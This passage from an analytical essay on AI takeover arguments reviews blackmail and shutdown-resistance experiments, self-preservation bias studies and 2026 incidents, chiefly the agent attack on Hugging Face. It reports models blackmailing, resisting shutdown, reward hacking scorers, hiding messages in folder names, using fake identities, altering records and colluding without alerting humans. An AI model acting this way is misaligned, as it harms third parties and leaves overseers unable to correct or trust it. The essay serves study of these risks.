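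Buterin says his argument holds only if the leading AI does not control every police force and defence system, cannot disable the others by hacking, and does not dominate the flow of information so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves. The race ending does not meet the first condition, because by then Consensus-1 has replaced both rival systems and the world has no independent second-best AI to install the filters. His argument works well against the idea that a lead in intelligence is enough for a quick victory, but less well once people have put one system in charge of their factories and defences.

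How capable the AI must be therefore depends on how much people have already given it. In Christiano's story, the AIs never need a secret weapon, because they already do nearly all the world's work. OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay giving its author's views rather than the company's, describes a similar path. Companies that run without human labour outcompete the rest, human managers who only slow them down take their "hands off the wheel", and people lose their primacy without anybody attacking them. The AIs on this path have to be better at business than people are. That is a high standard, but business is an ordinary kind of ability, so an objection only to godlike competence doesn't apply to this version.

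### What tests of present systems show

Researchers have measured abilities that resemble three of the steps.

The first is breaking into computer networks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to attack. In April 2026, it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete them all, in 3 of 10 attempts. Sable's theft of its own weights would require similar skill, so critics can't dismiss that step as magic. But the simulated network had no security staff, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. The test also ended where Sable's difficulties would begin, when it has to earn money, rent computers and stay hidden for months. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 attacked a real company, and that case needs to be considered separately.

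The same skill helps defenders, as Buterin expects. The OpenAI essay reports that AI systems have found critical flaws in some of the internet's core infrastructure, and that people are urgently disclosing them to strengthen security worldwide. Some call the episode "Black October". The defenders had the capability early enough to use it this time. Whether that continues depends on how quickly companies install the fixes and how soon attackers get equally good models.

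The second ability is persuasion. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues, from AISI and the University of Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters, and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. This is evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would have no large advantage over trained people. It does not quite refute them, because their prediction was about persuading people to act against their own interests, and many people are glad to have given to charity.

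*AI 2027* requires less than this in one way, because Agent-5 can rely mostly on giving useful advice. It requires more in another, because an official deciding whether to give an AI control of weapons has months to think, colleagues who disagree and perhaps another AI to consult. A donor who talks with a chatbot for a few minutes has none of these, so the experiment does not test the decisive conversations in the story.

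The evidence on biology is the weakest. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a study led by the organisation Active Site, randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with or without AI models. Both groups could use the internet. About 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core series of laboratory tasks, compared with about 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent).

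With so few successes, the trial could have missed a substantial benefit, and the group with AI did slightly better on most of the separate tasks. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that a chatbot in the summer of 2025 could turn a beginner into a skilled biologist. The models it tested are now more than a year old, and no comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models seems to have appeared. The trial tested whether novices could carry out known procedures with help, but the AIs in both stories have to invent a new disease and predict how it will behave in millions of people. A larger trial of the same design would not show whether any system could do that.

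## Laboratory experiments on misbehaving language models

Tests of hacking or persuasion measure what a model can do, but a takeover would also require a model inclined to attempt one. Researchers look for this inclination by placing language models in staged situations where misbehaving would help them finish a task or escape replacement. The two best-known experiments, on blackmail and on shutdown, both produced behaviour that looks like instrumental convergence. Such experiments make parts of the takeover stories testable, but researchers disagree about why the models behaved as they did.

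### Blackmail at a fictional company

In June 2025, Lynch and colleagues published *Agentic Misalignment*, an Anthropic study of 16 models from several developers. Each model handled email for a fictional company, usually with a goal in its instructions, such as serving American interests. It could learn from the emails that an executive, Kyle, planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. that day and was having an affair. Many models threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's later investigation of the behaviour, reproduces the reasoning of a model that called blackmail "an ethical gray area" and went ahead because the stakes were high.

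In the main version, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed Kyle in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. When Lynch and colleagues gave the models no explicit goal and a replacement with the same priorities, most still blackmailed him. In their reasoning, some wrote that they had served the company well, so shutting them down must be bad for it. Others wrote that the new system might not really share their priorities, or that self-preservation was critical. When the models faced neither replacement nor a conflict with the company's plans, they behaved as intended. Explicit instructions not to misuse personal information made blackmail less common but didn't stop it.

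In another version, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. It blackmailed Kyle in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it said it was being tested. This counts against the simple explanation that models misbehave because they know nothing is at stake. It doesn't prove that believing the situation was real caused the blackmail, because the researchers didn't assign that belief at random. A model acting out a thriller might also say the situation was real as part of the story.

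Lynch and colleagues also tested a more extreme scenario, summarised in *I must delete the evidence* (2026), in which an executive is trapped in a room that is running out of oxygen. Models often let him die. The researchers called this set-up "highly improbable". They had also written the blackmail scenario so that the model had few other ways to protect its goal. According to *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026), Anthropic has not observed the blackmail in practice. The rates therefore show how models behave when they have the means to blackmail someone and few other options, and can't be used to estimate how often they would do so in an ordinary office.

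### Shutdown in the middle of a maths test

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI behaviour, ran a simpler test, which Thorstad (2026) describes in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. The researchers asked 13 models to solve a list of maths problems, using a command to fetch each one. Partway through, the model received a message saying that the next use of the command would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it answered further problems anyway. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

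These rates are not very surprising, because the models had a task and no instruction to put shutdown first. The effect of adding such an instruction is more informative. When the prompt told models to allow the shutdown, resistance fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67 per cent when the prompt added that models should allow the shutdown even if it interrupted their work, but fell to 2 per cent when the prompt said that shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

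Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind ran a similar experiment, starting with Gemini 2.5 Pro. By their stricter standard, a model complied only if it immediately fetched the next problem and so let the shutdown happen. Under the original instructions, Gemini complied in 7 per cent of 1,000 runs. In many of the other runs, it did something short of sabotage, such as trying to hand in its answers early or save its work. When the researchers warned it in advance and told it to comply, it complied in 84 per cent of runs. In the rest, it reasoned that it had to finish its main task or at least keep its progress.

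They then made the order of priority explicit and told the model to comply by continuing to fetch problems. Gemini complied in all 1,000 runs. It also complied in all 1,000 runs of a version that said it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model, which should have provoked any survival drive it had. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini complied every time as well, in 500 runs of each version. Even without the clearer instructions, all three models complied every time when the shutdown came after they had handed in their answers, so the motive to resist disappeared once the task was done, as LeCun had said of the coffee robot.

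Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that unclear instructions explained the models' resistance to shutdown better than a desire to survive. One of the Palisade researchers agrees that the resistance came largely from something like a drive to finish the task. But instrumental convergence requires only that drive, as in the off-switch example. The clearer instructions work like a penalty for touching the switch.

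The experiment therefore supports the basic logic of the takeover argument while giving some reassurance about present models. A system that protects itself only to complete a task its user set will stop doing so when the user clearly tells it to, but one with a lasting goal of its own might not. The reassurance depends on somebody thinking of the right instruction beforehand, and Rajamanoharan and Nanda do not claim that theirs would work everywhere. In their tests, Palisade's clarified prompts worked less well than their own. Even a perfect record over 1,000 runs is compatible with a failure rate of about 0.3 per cent, or 3,000 failures in a million uses.

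Thorstad accepts that some models resist shutdown in some situations and that future ones probably will too, unless developers intervene. He objects to inferring that models would resist even when their actions were about to cause an existential catastrophe. The maths test was a single task that involved no harm, and most of the resistance came from Grok 4. An agent that cares about human welfare as well as maths problems would have a strong reason to accept shutdown in a catastrophe, though it may have none during a maths test. He is right that the experiment does not establish that models would resist in a catastrophe, but it was also too mild to be evidence that they wouldn't.

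### What the chimpanzees were saying

The most thorough criticism of this kind of research is *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK's AI Security Institute. The paper compares the research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. A chimpanzee named Washoe learned 132 signs, and her trainers were thrilled when she saw a swan and signed "water bird". The psychologist Herb Terrace hoped that his chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, would interpret for wild relatives. But when Terrace recorded the sessions and counted the signs, he found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim. Nim's longest sequence was 16 signs, in which he asked for an orange over and over. Funding for the field collapsed after Terrace published his results.

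Summerfield and colleagues find similar faults in studies of scheming, which they take to include any covert, strategic pursuit of misaligned goals. Many claims rest on anecdotes. In a famous one, GPT-4 deceived a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit, but people who retell it often leave out that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and did the browsing. Other studies lack a suitable control condition. In a study of models cheating at chess, o3 tried to rewrite the position of the pieces in 74 per cent of games, but the study's definition of a hack also included unexpected moves, which might just have been bad ones.

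They also object to words such as "pretending" and "willing" because these imply beliefs and desires that nobody has shown a model to have. They attribute these faults to a lack of theory. In their view, researchers give a model one goal, hint at another and call the result scheming if the model follows the hint, without explaining how scheming differs from following instructions badly. As a control for the shutdown experiments, they propose telling a model to recommend dessert A, letting it learn that dessert B is better, and checking whether its recommendation wavers. If it wavers just as much, the shutdown result may mostly reflect contradictory instructions and seem frightening only because of the cover story.

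Not all of this applies to the blackmail study, which reported rates for many models and included a condition with no threat and no conflict. But its scenario was contrived, and it had no human comparison group, so nobody knows how many employees would blackmail Kyle in the same position with no other way out. The 96 per cent rate seems higher than it would be among people, but a human figure would make it more informative.

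The comparison with apes also fails in one respect. Nim's signs mattered only if they meant something, so the discovery collapsed once Terrace explained them as begging. A blackmail email is a threat whatever produced it, though critics can dispute the model's motive and how often it would write one in real life. Summerfield and colleagues want better experiments because they take the risk of scheming seriously, and the re-run with clearer shutdown instructions is close to what they asked for.

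### Playing a part or pursuing a goal

The role-play explanation starts from the fact that a language model learns to continue many kinds of text, including thrillers about cornered AIs. Summerfield and colleagues compare models to an actor who can convincingly play a gangster. The audience can learn little from the performance about what the actor wants or what he will do after the show.

The alternative is that the system has a stable goal, which it carries from one situation to the next. Researchers can try to distinguish this from role-playing by changing details of the scenario, such as names or the setting, while keeping the stakes the same. A system playing a role should behave differently when the role changes, whereas a system with a stable goal should keep pursuing it despite the new details and adapt its methods to the circumstances.

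Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 23 models whether a company should replace one AI system with another that scores slightly better on average. They presented each of 1,000 scenarios twice, first telling the model that it was the system in use and then that it was the proposed replacement. They counted how often a model recommended keeping the old system when told it was that system, but installing the new one when told it was the replacement.

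For 13 of the 23 models, this happened in more than 40 per cent of scenarios. Models often raised the costs and risks of switching in the first role and dismissed them in the second. The rate ranged from 3.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7 per cent for a version of Grok 4. It was usually lower when models reasoned at length before answering. For one Qwen model, it was 76.6 per cent in the ordinary version and 33.2 per cent in the reasoning version.

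Migliarini and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards self-preservation, by which they mean preserving whatever identity the prompt assigns. But a model that argues for whatever role it is given would score the same. Asking the models to represent rival photocopier makers would help to separate these explanations, since neither role would involve the model's survival. Under either explanation, the results don't show loyalty to one particular system across situations, which is what Agent-4 has in *AI 2027*.

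The next table compares three such changes. In one, by Kutasov and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 had a chance to sabotage cancer research, and the researchers changed only the name of the AI in the story.

| Change | A model playing a part should | A model with a stable goal should | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rename the AI in the story | Behave differently | Behave the same | Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more under names other than Claude |
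| Swap sides in the same decision | Argue for its new side | Prefer the same outcome | 13 of 23 models switched in their own favour in over 40% of scenarios |
| Say that shutdown takes priority | Comply | Resist, if the goal is strong enough | Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini always complied |

All three results fit role-play or plain instruction-following better than a strong, stable survival goal. But they come mostly from 2025 models and don't rule out a weak survival goal that clear instructions can override.

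A study from the University of California found that models also act to protect other models from shutdown. Fortune (2026) reports that they may be copying a human pattern, since people protect relatives and even strangers. The researchers also mention "AI solidarity" as a possible explanation. The first explanation seems simpler, because the training data contains a huge number of examples of people protecting one another. In either case, the behaviour would hinder someone trying to switch off a faulty system.

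### Stories about AI in the training data

If models are playing a part, they must have learned it somewhere. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether writing about AI affects how models behave. They trained four versions of a fairly small model, with 6.9 billion parameters, from scratch. They trained the first on ordinary web text. For the second, they removed most discussion of AI from the text, along with fictional villains such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. For the other two, they added invented documents to ordinary text, making up about 1 per cent of the total. These showed AIs in difficult situations, behaving badly in one version's documents and well in the other's.

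They then described thousands of situations to the models and had them choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in each. In one, based on the passage of *AI 2027* in which Agent-4 designs its successor, the model had to choose whether to make its own successor loyal to its developers or to the model itself. The situations were divided into two sets, and the researchers had written invented documents about only one set.

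| Training text | Misaligned choices, situations in the invented documents | Misaligned choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

With the bad examples, the model chose the misaligned action 51 per cent of the time, up from 45. Picking answers at random would give about the same result, so the increase doesn't show that the examples made the model prefer misaligned actions. In the other situations, the bad examples made no difference. The good examples had a much larger effect, which carried over to situations they had not covered.

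Commercial developers train a model further after this stage to make it helpful and safe. When Tice and colleagues did the same and told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the model with good examples. So what a model reads about AI affects its behaviour, but bad examples do not always make it more misaligned. The model with bad examples ended up less misaligned than the ordinary one, though other ways of adding such documents caused a lasting increase in misalignment.

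Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic reached a related conclusion about the blackmail. They considered whether Claude's later training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, but found that more of this training slightly reduced it, which suggested a different cause. Claude 4's safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats and had hardly covered situations where the model acts on its own with tools such as email. They think that in an unfamiliar situation, the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned about AIs from such stories, most likely science fiction.

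To test this, they trained models on invented stories about AIs that behave well, none of which was specifically about blackmail. A large set of these stories, combined with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. This shows that stories can help reduce the behaviour, but not that stories caused it, since a remedy can work without reversing the original cause. Kutasov and colleagues also reduced misbehaviour in the tests from 22 per cent to almost zero without using any stories, by training the model on conversations in which it advised users about their own ethical dilemmas.

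The company was less careful in public, saying that the original source of the behavior was "internet text that portrays AI as evil" (Euronews, 2026). The technology site Silicon Canals later corrected an article that had presented science fiction as the proven cause.

The Next Web (2026) observes that if the model was only repeating a pattern from its training data, its behaviour isn't mysterious in the way that real goals would be. The model could still do harm, because an agent with access to a company's email sends real messages even when it is playing a role. If it stayed in character for weeks and planned accordingly, knowing that it was acting would do little to protect the people it threatened.

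If the behaviour comes from fiction, it would also be most likely when it is most dangerous, because an AI that discovers a secret plan to shut it down, and has the means to stop it, is in a situation much closer to a film plot than to routine office work. Writers of takeover stories may therefore be adding slightly to the problem they describe. But if the fault comes from text, developers can try to correct it with other text, and Tice and colleagues found that adding good examples worked better than removing bad ones.

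### Human drives or alien drives

Yudkowsky and Soares cite six cases of misbehaviour to support their view that training gives AIs alien drives. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed and schemed in tests, and several models let a person die in a fictional emergency devised by Anthropic. Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on programming tasks. Grok called itself "MechaHitler", an update made ChatGPT absurdly flattering, and chatbots drove some users into delusion, psychosis and suicide. Barnett and colleagues reply that all of this behaviour looks human, because people also blackmail, cheat and flatter, and Grok named itself after a person.

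A network that has learned from human writing will express almost any drive in human terms, so appearances can't settle this. Asking where each behaviour came from is more useful. If models picked up a fault by imitating people, changing the text they learn from should change it, but a fault they learned because it earned rewards could appear without any human example, and changing the text might not remove it.

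The blackmail fits the first description fairly well, since stories reduced it. But the model seems to have imitated a fictional machine, which is a human idea of how something inhuman would behave. The drive is therefore human in origin, but it isn't a normal human motive, since real employees don't face deletion.

The cheating and the flattery fit the second description better. A programming task that rewards a model for passing tests also rewards it for rigging them, and training on users' approval rewards flattery. The simulated bicycle that circled its starting point in 1998 had not been trained on any text. Kutasov and colleagues say they do not expect their stories to stop a model from learning to cheat when its training rewards cheating. These cases give some support to Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that developers get something other than what they meant to train. They give little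 support to the word "alien", because engineers can see what the reward was and why it led to the behaviour.

Barnett and colleagues also argue that Yudkowsky and Soares, who favour making humans more intelligent, should accept superintelligent AIs that are morally similar to humans. This would be reassuring if the models resembled people in general, but in the six cases they resemble people whom nobody would want to make superintelligent. Barnett and colleagues reply that such behaviour is as rare in chatbots as violent antisemitism is in people, which seems right for everyday use. But several models usually misbehaved in the blackmail test, which suggests that misbehaviour is rare elsewhere partly because models are seldom in that position.

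### When the model suspects a test

Later models do much better on the original test. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same research, says that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 ever blackmails anyone in it. But Silicon Canals points to a footnote that says Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate below 1 per cent rather than zero, and that later models may have read descriptions of the test during training.

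*Narration-of-Thought* (2026) includes a small independent repeat on four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. No model took the harmful action in any of the 48 runs, which covered the blackmail scenario and another about corporate espionage. Each model faced the blackmail scenario only six times, so even a model that blackmails 39 per cent of the time would have had a 5 per cent chance of never doing so in those runs. At least half of the blackmail runs also hit a length limit before the model had finished, though its reasoning was heading towards refusal. The researchers suspect that developers' training now covers the published scenarios because they have become so familiar, and they call for harder and less public ones.

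If a model has been trained on situations similar to a test, a perfect score may mean that it has become safer or only that it has learned that test. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 directly on situations similar to the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. Yet in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not had such training. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training for the test can hide a problem without removing much of it.

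Evaluation awareness makes both good and bad results harder to interpret. When a model that suspects a test behaves well, it may be behaving well for the examiner. The figures for Claude Opus 4 show how large the distortion could be, assuming that the model's stated belief really did affect its conduct. If it recognised the test in nine runs out of ten, its overall blackmail rate would be

0.9 × 6.5 + 0.1 × 55.1 ≈ 11 per cent,

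although it would resort to blackmail in more than half of the situations it took to be real.

A model that behaves badly when it suspects a test may be trying to solve a puzzle. In a third of the runs where Gemini failed to comply with the shutdown under the original instructions, its reasoning mentioned that the shutdown message might be part of the real challenge. There were fewer failures after an advance warning, but the share among them was 89 per cent.

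Such suspicions are still common. In *Trilemma* (2026), AI agents worked on behalf of the employees of an invented organisation, and 90 of 350 agents (26 per cent) wrote something that treated the situation, the people or the data as constructed. Others may have had the same suspicion without writing it down. Summerfield and colleagues object to the term "evaluation awareness" because some of the evidence for it comes from models that sort other models' transcripts into tests and real conversations. They point out that a program can tell indoor photographs from outdoor ones without being able to tell whether its own computer is indoors. The objection applies less to agents that raise doubts about their own situation while they work, although those doubts may be part of a role.

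Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, graded 19 studies of models available up to mid-2025. They rated the evidence for both self-preservation and strategic deception "weakly plausible", a grade that describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. The evidence was broadest for strategic deception. Several independent groups have observed models misleading people in staged tests, but it remains unclear whether the models were pursuing a goal or following a pattern suggested by the prompt. The evidence leaned slightly against situational awareness, which includes a model's knowledge of its own circumstances.

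None of the 19 studies scored highly for resembling real use. Uuk and colleagues think that, for the most dangerous behaviours, no responsible study may ever score highly. A fully convincing test of whether an AI would seize control would have to give it a real opportunity to do so.

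## What unauthorised actions by AI agents in 2026 show

In 2026, two AI companies and a government institute accidentally gave their agents real opportunities to do harm, though nothing close to a chance of seizing control. Agents taking hacking tests acted against people and organisations that had nothing to do with the tests. No researcher had scripted these events, so one of the main objections to staged experiments doesn't apply. But developers and testers had switched off some of the usual safeguards, and few people use AI under those conditions.

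### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest case is the July attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI, whose agents carried out the attack, describes it in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the agents' conduct for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks. They spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. When they report what an agent "believed", they mean what it wrote in that reasoning.

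The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent must use a known flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called the flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant them to work alone and without internet access. Some of the tasks are impossible by mistake.

On 8 July, an agent stuck on an impossible task found that it could leave messages for other agents in a shared software store, and asked for help. Within a few hours more than 50 agents were posting there, and by 13 July about 1,200 had done so. They soon worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without using the flaw. They could have passed by submitting it, but some agents had got onto the internet, read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and concluded that the scorer would fail any agent that got the flag without using the flaw. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, but agents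 spent days trying to fool it. OpenAI says they did all this "for no improvement on evaluation score".

The attack grew out of this effort. Some agents were looking on Hugging Face for records of other test runs that would reveal how the scorer worked. One found working login credentials that users had left exposed on the internet. On 11 July, after an agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face's servers, hundreds abandoned other projects to join in. About 700 agents took part, including over 90 per cent of the 533 that had already been on the message board for at least four hours. According to OpenAI, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

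Wijk and colleagues had an AI classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined in the busiest period. It found that 97 were interested in information about the scorer or access to it, 89 in solutions or records of other runs, and 66 in shared credentials or infrastructure. Only 21 mentioned helping their peers. The scorer was the main motive for about 60 of the 100 agents. The researchers did not have time to check these classifications in detail. OpenAI gives more weight to the search for solutions, but on either account the agents were reward hacking.

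### Why the agents did it

OpenAI blames four patterns: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another. What the agents discussed on their message board is evidence of the second. Before the attack, no OpenAI model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These 198 tasks made up 93 per cent of those discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

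Most of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. OpenAI later reviewed that training and found that it had sometimes rewarded cheating. One agent was supposed to recreate a hidden program, but instead broke into the place where the program was stored, copied it and received a high reward. This sort of probing and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication both became more common during a training run that contributed to the model. OpenAI hasn't shown by experiment that these rewards caused the July attack. Still, its findings are better evidence that training can teach a system to do things its makers never wanted than an analogy with evolution is.

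In the fourth and least familiar pattern, one agent took another agent's message as authorisation. The first agent had paused because it recognised that it had no permission to run code on Hugging Face's systems, but it carried on after the other posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

### Anthropic and the UK institute

Two more disclosures followed within weeks. On 30 July, Anthropic revealed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). A malicious software package from one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems.

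On 28 July, the UK's AI Security Institute detected a case in its own testing. Its *Incident Report* describes "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations" by AI agents. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs, which involved seven models. Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19.

In the most serious episode, an agent tried to get the maintainer of a real software project to accept its code. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests*, partly citing CNN, reports that the agent used a fake identity and pressed human reviewers and their AI tools to run malicious code. When people questioned its actions, it altered earlier records and considered continuing under another name. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

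Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that AISI admitted its choices in designing the test had enabled the behaviour "to some degree", and that the agents had surprised it. AISI had disabled some safeguards and deliberately given the agents internet access. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, adds that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they were prohibited from doing online. But OpenAI said that the two actions by its model used the internet in ways the test's instructions did prohibit, so the agents had at least some rules.

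### How closely the cases match the stories

In the next table, "disputed" means that the evidence supports more than one reading.

| Feature of takeover stories | Hugging Face attack | AISI's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination | Present: hundreds of agents divided up the work | Disputed: the main episode centred on one agent |
| Persistence | Present: days of effort, passed on from agent to agent | Present: an agent carried on after people questioned it |
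| Concealment | Present towards automated checks, disputed towards people | Present: a fake identity and altered records |
| Pursuit of resources | Present: credentials, computers, administrator access | Disputed: an agent sought access to others' machines, but perhaps only for one challenge |
| Hostility to humans | Absent | Absent |
| People unable to stop it | Absent, but they took days | Absent: contained about an hour after detection |

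Anthropic's models also gained access to other organisations' systems during evaluations. Some of these evaluations took place about three months before the company disclosed the breaches, which suggests that people either didn't notice at the time or didn't say so.

The Hugging Face case most resembles fiction in how the agents coordinated. In the Sable story, copies of a model find one another and begin to work together, and many OpenAI agents did the same. Holden Karnofsky's argument that a large number of copies could substitute for superintelligence also depends on the copies cooperating. The OpenAI agents cooperated clumsily, though. Some ignored requests to pause, and one gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan.

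Agents also volunteered for experiments that might end their own runs so that others could learn about the scorer, which takeover stories don't lead a reader to expect. Many believed that they could no longer pass, and one wrote: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Their willingness to end their runs fits instrumental convergence, in which survival matters only as a means to a goal, but instrumental convergence doesn't explain why an agent would care about other agents' scores. OpenAI thinks that the unauthorised collaboration grew out of training in which agents worked together on shared tasks. If so, developers unintentionally created loyalty among agents, though nothing shows that it would last beyond the test.

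The evidence on concealment is weaker than it looks. At least 96 transcripts contain false records that agents created while testing ways to disguise their commands. The false records that Wijk and colleagues found were all small and obvious, and the agents that explained them said they were meant to deceive the scorer. Attempts to deceive people were rare, and the clearest were harmless-sounding descriptions attached to malicious code. But there was so much material that the investigators left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model that had taken part in the attack. They noticed that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

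OpenAI had also set the dates that the inquiry covered, agreed its questions with the investigators, and could remove non-public information from the report. In the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, a commenter criticised these terms and wanted the investigators to have the sort of access that American air-crash investigators have. The questions did not cover whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, which a reader worried about takeover would most want to know.

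Nobody has reported any sign that the agents wanted to hurt people. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who helped write the company's analysis, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". A few agents refused to join the attack. Another asked the board whether it could email a dataset's owner to request access, and dropped the idea when a fellow agent vetoed it as manipulative. Yet many knew that the attack wasn't allowed and carried on. Wijk and colleagues found that only three to six agents considered alerting a human, and none did. This counts against plans to have AIs monitor other AIs, although nobody had given these agents that job or an obvious way to report.

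People did stop the attack. A large share of the agents stopped running at the same time on 12 July, for reasons the investigators couldn't establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on the 13th. Some of those didn't seem to detect that they had been shut out. One put the failure down to an overloaded service and planned to wait. Others kept working inside OpenAI's network and gained administrator access to a research cluster on 19 July, the day an alert led staff to investigate. OpenAI began stopping the test runs soon afterwards.

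### A security failure, or goal pursuit without malice?

Jerry Kaplan, who called extinction by AI "a made-up risk", treated the incidents in September and October 2026 as failures of security and engineering. Much evidence supports this view. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs of trouble. A team saw an agent using an improvised message board in late May. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run, and those on call advised that it need not stop. OpenAI already had software that monitors agents' reasoning, but wasn't running it on this test. The company calculates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

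Others see the same events as examples of what Bostrom and Omohundro described, an AI pursuing a goal without malice. The agents had a task, and they sought credentials and computing power because these seemed useful for it. OpenAI accepts part of both readings. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that its failure was as much about alignment as security.

The two readings mostly answer different questions. Weak security explains how the agents got out, but not why they looked for a way out, since an ordinary program in a badly secured sandbox just stays there. Kaplan's reading would be a real alternative if better security were the only fix needed, but one of OpenAI's findings counts against that. Giving a model the instructions and software set-up of OpenAI's public ChatGPT product could reduce its tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor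 of more than 100. Instructions leave security unchanged but affect what the model tries to do, much as clearer wording stopped models from resisting shutdown in the laboratory.

The same finding counts against the idea of a fixed drive towards power, because a drive that mostly disappears under a different set-up depends heavily on circumstances. OpenAI calls the attack an "outlier scenario", which needed impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that drew agents away from their work. Developers can remove each of these conditions if they know about it in advance.

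It is hard to believe that the Hugging Face attack was a publicity stunt, though Pinsent Masons notes that some commentators suspected one. The victim disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI linked it to its own agents, and a government institute with nothing to sell then reported similar behaviour.

### What each side had predicted

Kaplan gave his reading after the events, so it can't count as a successful prediction. The theorists of instrumental convergence had said since 2008 that goal-seeking systems would try to acquire resources nobody had offered them. They deserve credit for that prediction, but not for the treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well during tests and hides its reasoning. These agents misbehaved during a test and wrote down what they were doing in mostly readable English. *AI 2027* had named readable reasoning as a reason for optimism. The transcripts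 did make the investigation possible, but they didn't prevent anything in July because no monitor was reading them.

Barnett and colleagues, of Mechanize, were right to name reward hacking among the most plausible future risks. The attack on Hugging Face is reward hacking on a scale that few people had imagined. The category now stretches to include hundreds of agents breaking into another company.

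The sceptics' claim that developers make AI safe by noticing faults and patching them held up less well. In early July, OpenAI closed the security holes it had found and rebuilt the software store, which also erased the first message board. The tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had created a new board, this time hiding their messages in folder names. This looks like a fault that returned after a repair in a form that was harder to detect, which would count against the sceptics. But the case is only partial, because the people in charge of the repair had not understood that the message board mattered, so nobody had yet tried to train the behaviour out of the model. The episode is stronger evidence that people can overlook a fault than that they can't correct it. A better test is whether agents do something similar after OpenAI's new training and monitoring.

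In 2019, LeCun had likened such worries to predicting deaths from cars without brakes. OpenAI had the equivalent of brakes in its safeguards, but removed them to test the model's full capabilities, which the safeguards would have hidden. This was a sensible reason, but the resulting incident still involved a third party.

### The quiet record of everyday use

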